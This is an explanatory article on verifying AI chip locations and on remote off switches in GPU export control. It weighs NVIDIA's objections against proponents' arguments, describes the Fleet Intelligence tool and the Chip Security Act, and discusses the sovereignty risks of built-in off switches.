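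The most popular method of checking a chip's location measures delay. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away along the cable. A chip in Shenzhen couldn't pass as one in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away, because the round trip to a server there would take at least 25 milliseconds. The owner could add delay to make the chip seem farther away but couldn't make the signal faster.

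In *No Backdoors*, NVIDIA objects to a stronger measure, a switch or built-in control that could disable a GPU without its owner's knowledge or consent. NVIDIA argues that such a control would create a single point of failure and "be a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had also argued that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible.

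Proponents answer that location checks need little new technology. Modern GPUs can already prove their identity with a signature, and a demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 has worked, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. NVIDIA has since moved closer to this position. On 30 November 2026 it announced that specialist GPU cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which reports where GPUs are. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and NVIDIA will also inspect some sites in person, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Fleet Intelligence is a program on the customer's server, not a tracker or off switch built into the chip, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*.

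The proponents have the better case on location checks. A check that only requires a chip to sign a message gives an attacker no obvious way to change the chip's calculations. It can still fail, because someone who extracted a chip's key could use a small computer in Malaysia to sign replies for a chip in China. The government would then be wrong about where one chip is, but the owner's work would be unaffected. Software that sends data from the server to NVIDIA adds somewhat more risk, since it needs access to the machine and regular updates.

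NVIDIA has the better case on remote limits. An attacker who wants to disable a fleet today has to find a flaw in its firmware or steal a key for signing updates, and then get the machines to accept the update. A built-in switch would remove most of that work for anyone who obtained its key. A licence that expires unless the maker renews it would need no off command, but an outage at the licensing server could stop healthy chips everywhere. Makers can already disable chips through a bad update, but operators usually decide when to install an update and can test it on a few machines first.

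The Chip Security Act mainly requires tracking rather than a remote off switch. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill also orders a study of further safeguards. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* interpreted an earlier version as leaving room for remote off switches.

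A country that runs its hospitals and armed forces on imported accelerators would depend on a few foreign companies, and a remote limit would also give a foreign government a way to switch the chips off. China has already questioned NVIDIA about alleged backdoors in the H20, without publishing evidence of one. If the chips had an official off switch, China could raise the same concern without having to show that a hidden backdoor exists.
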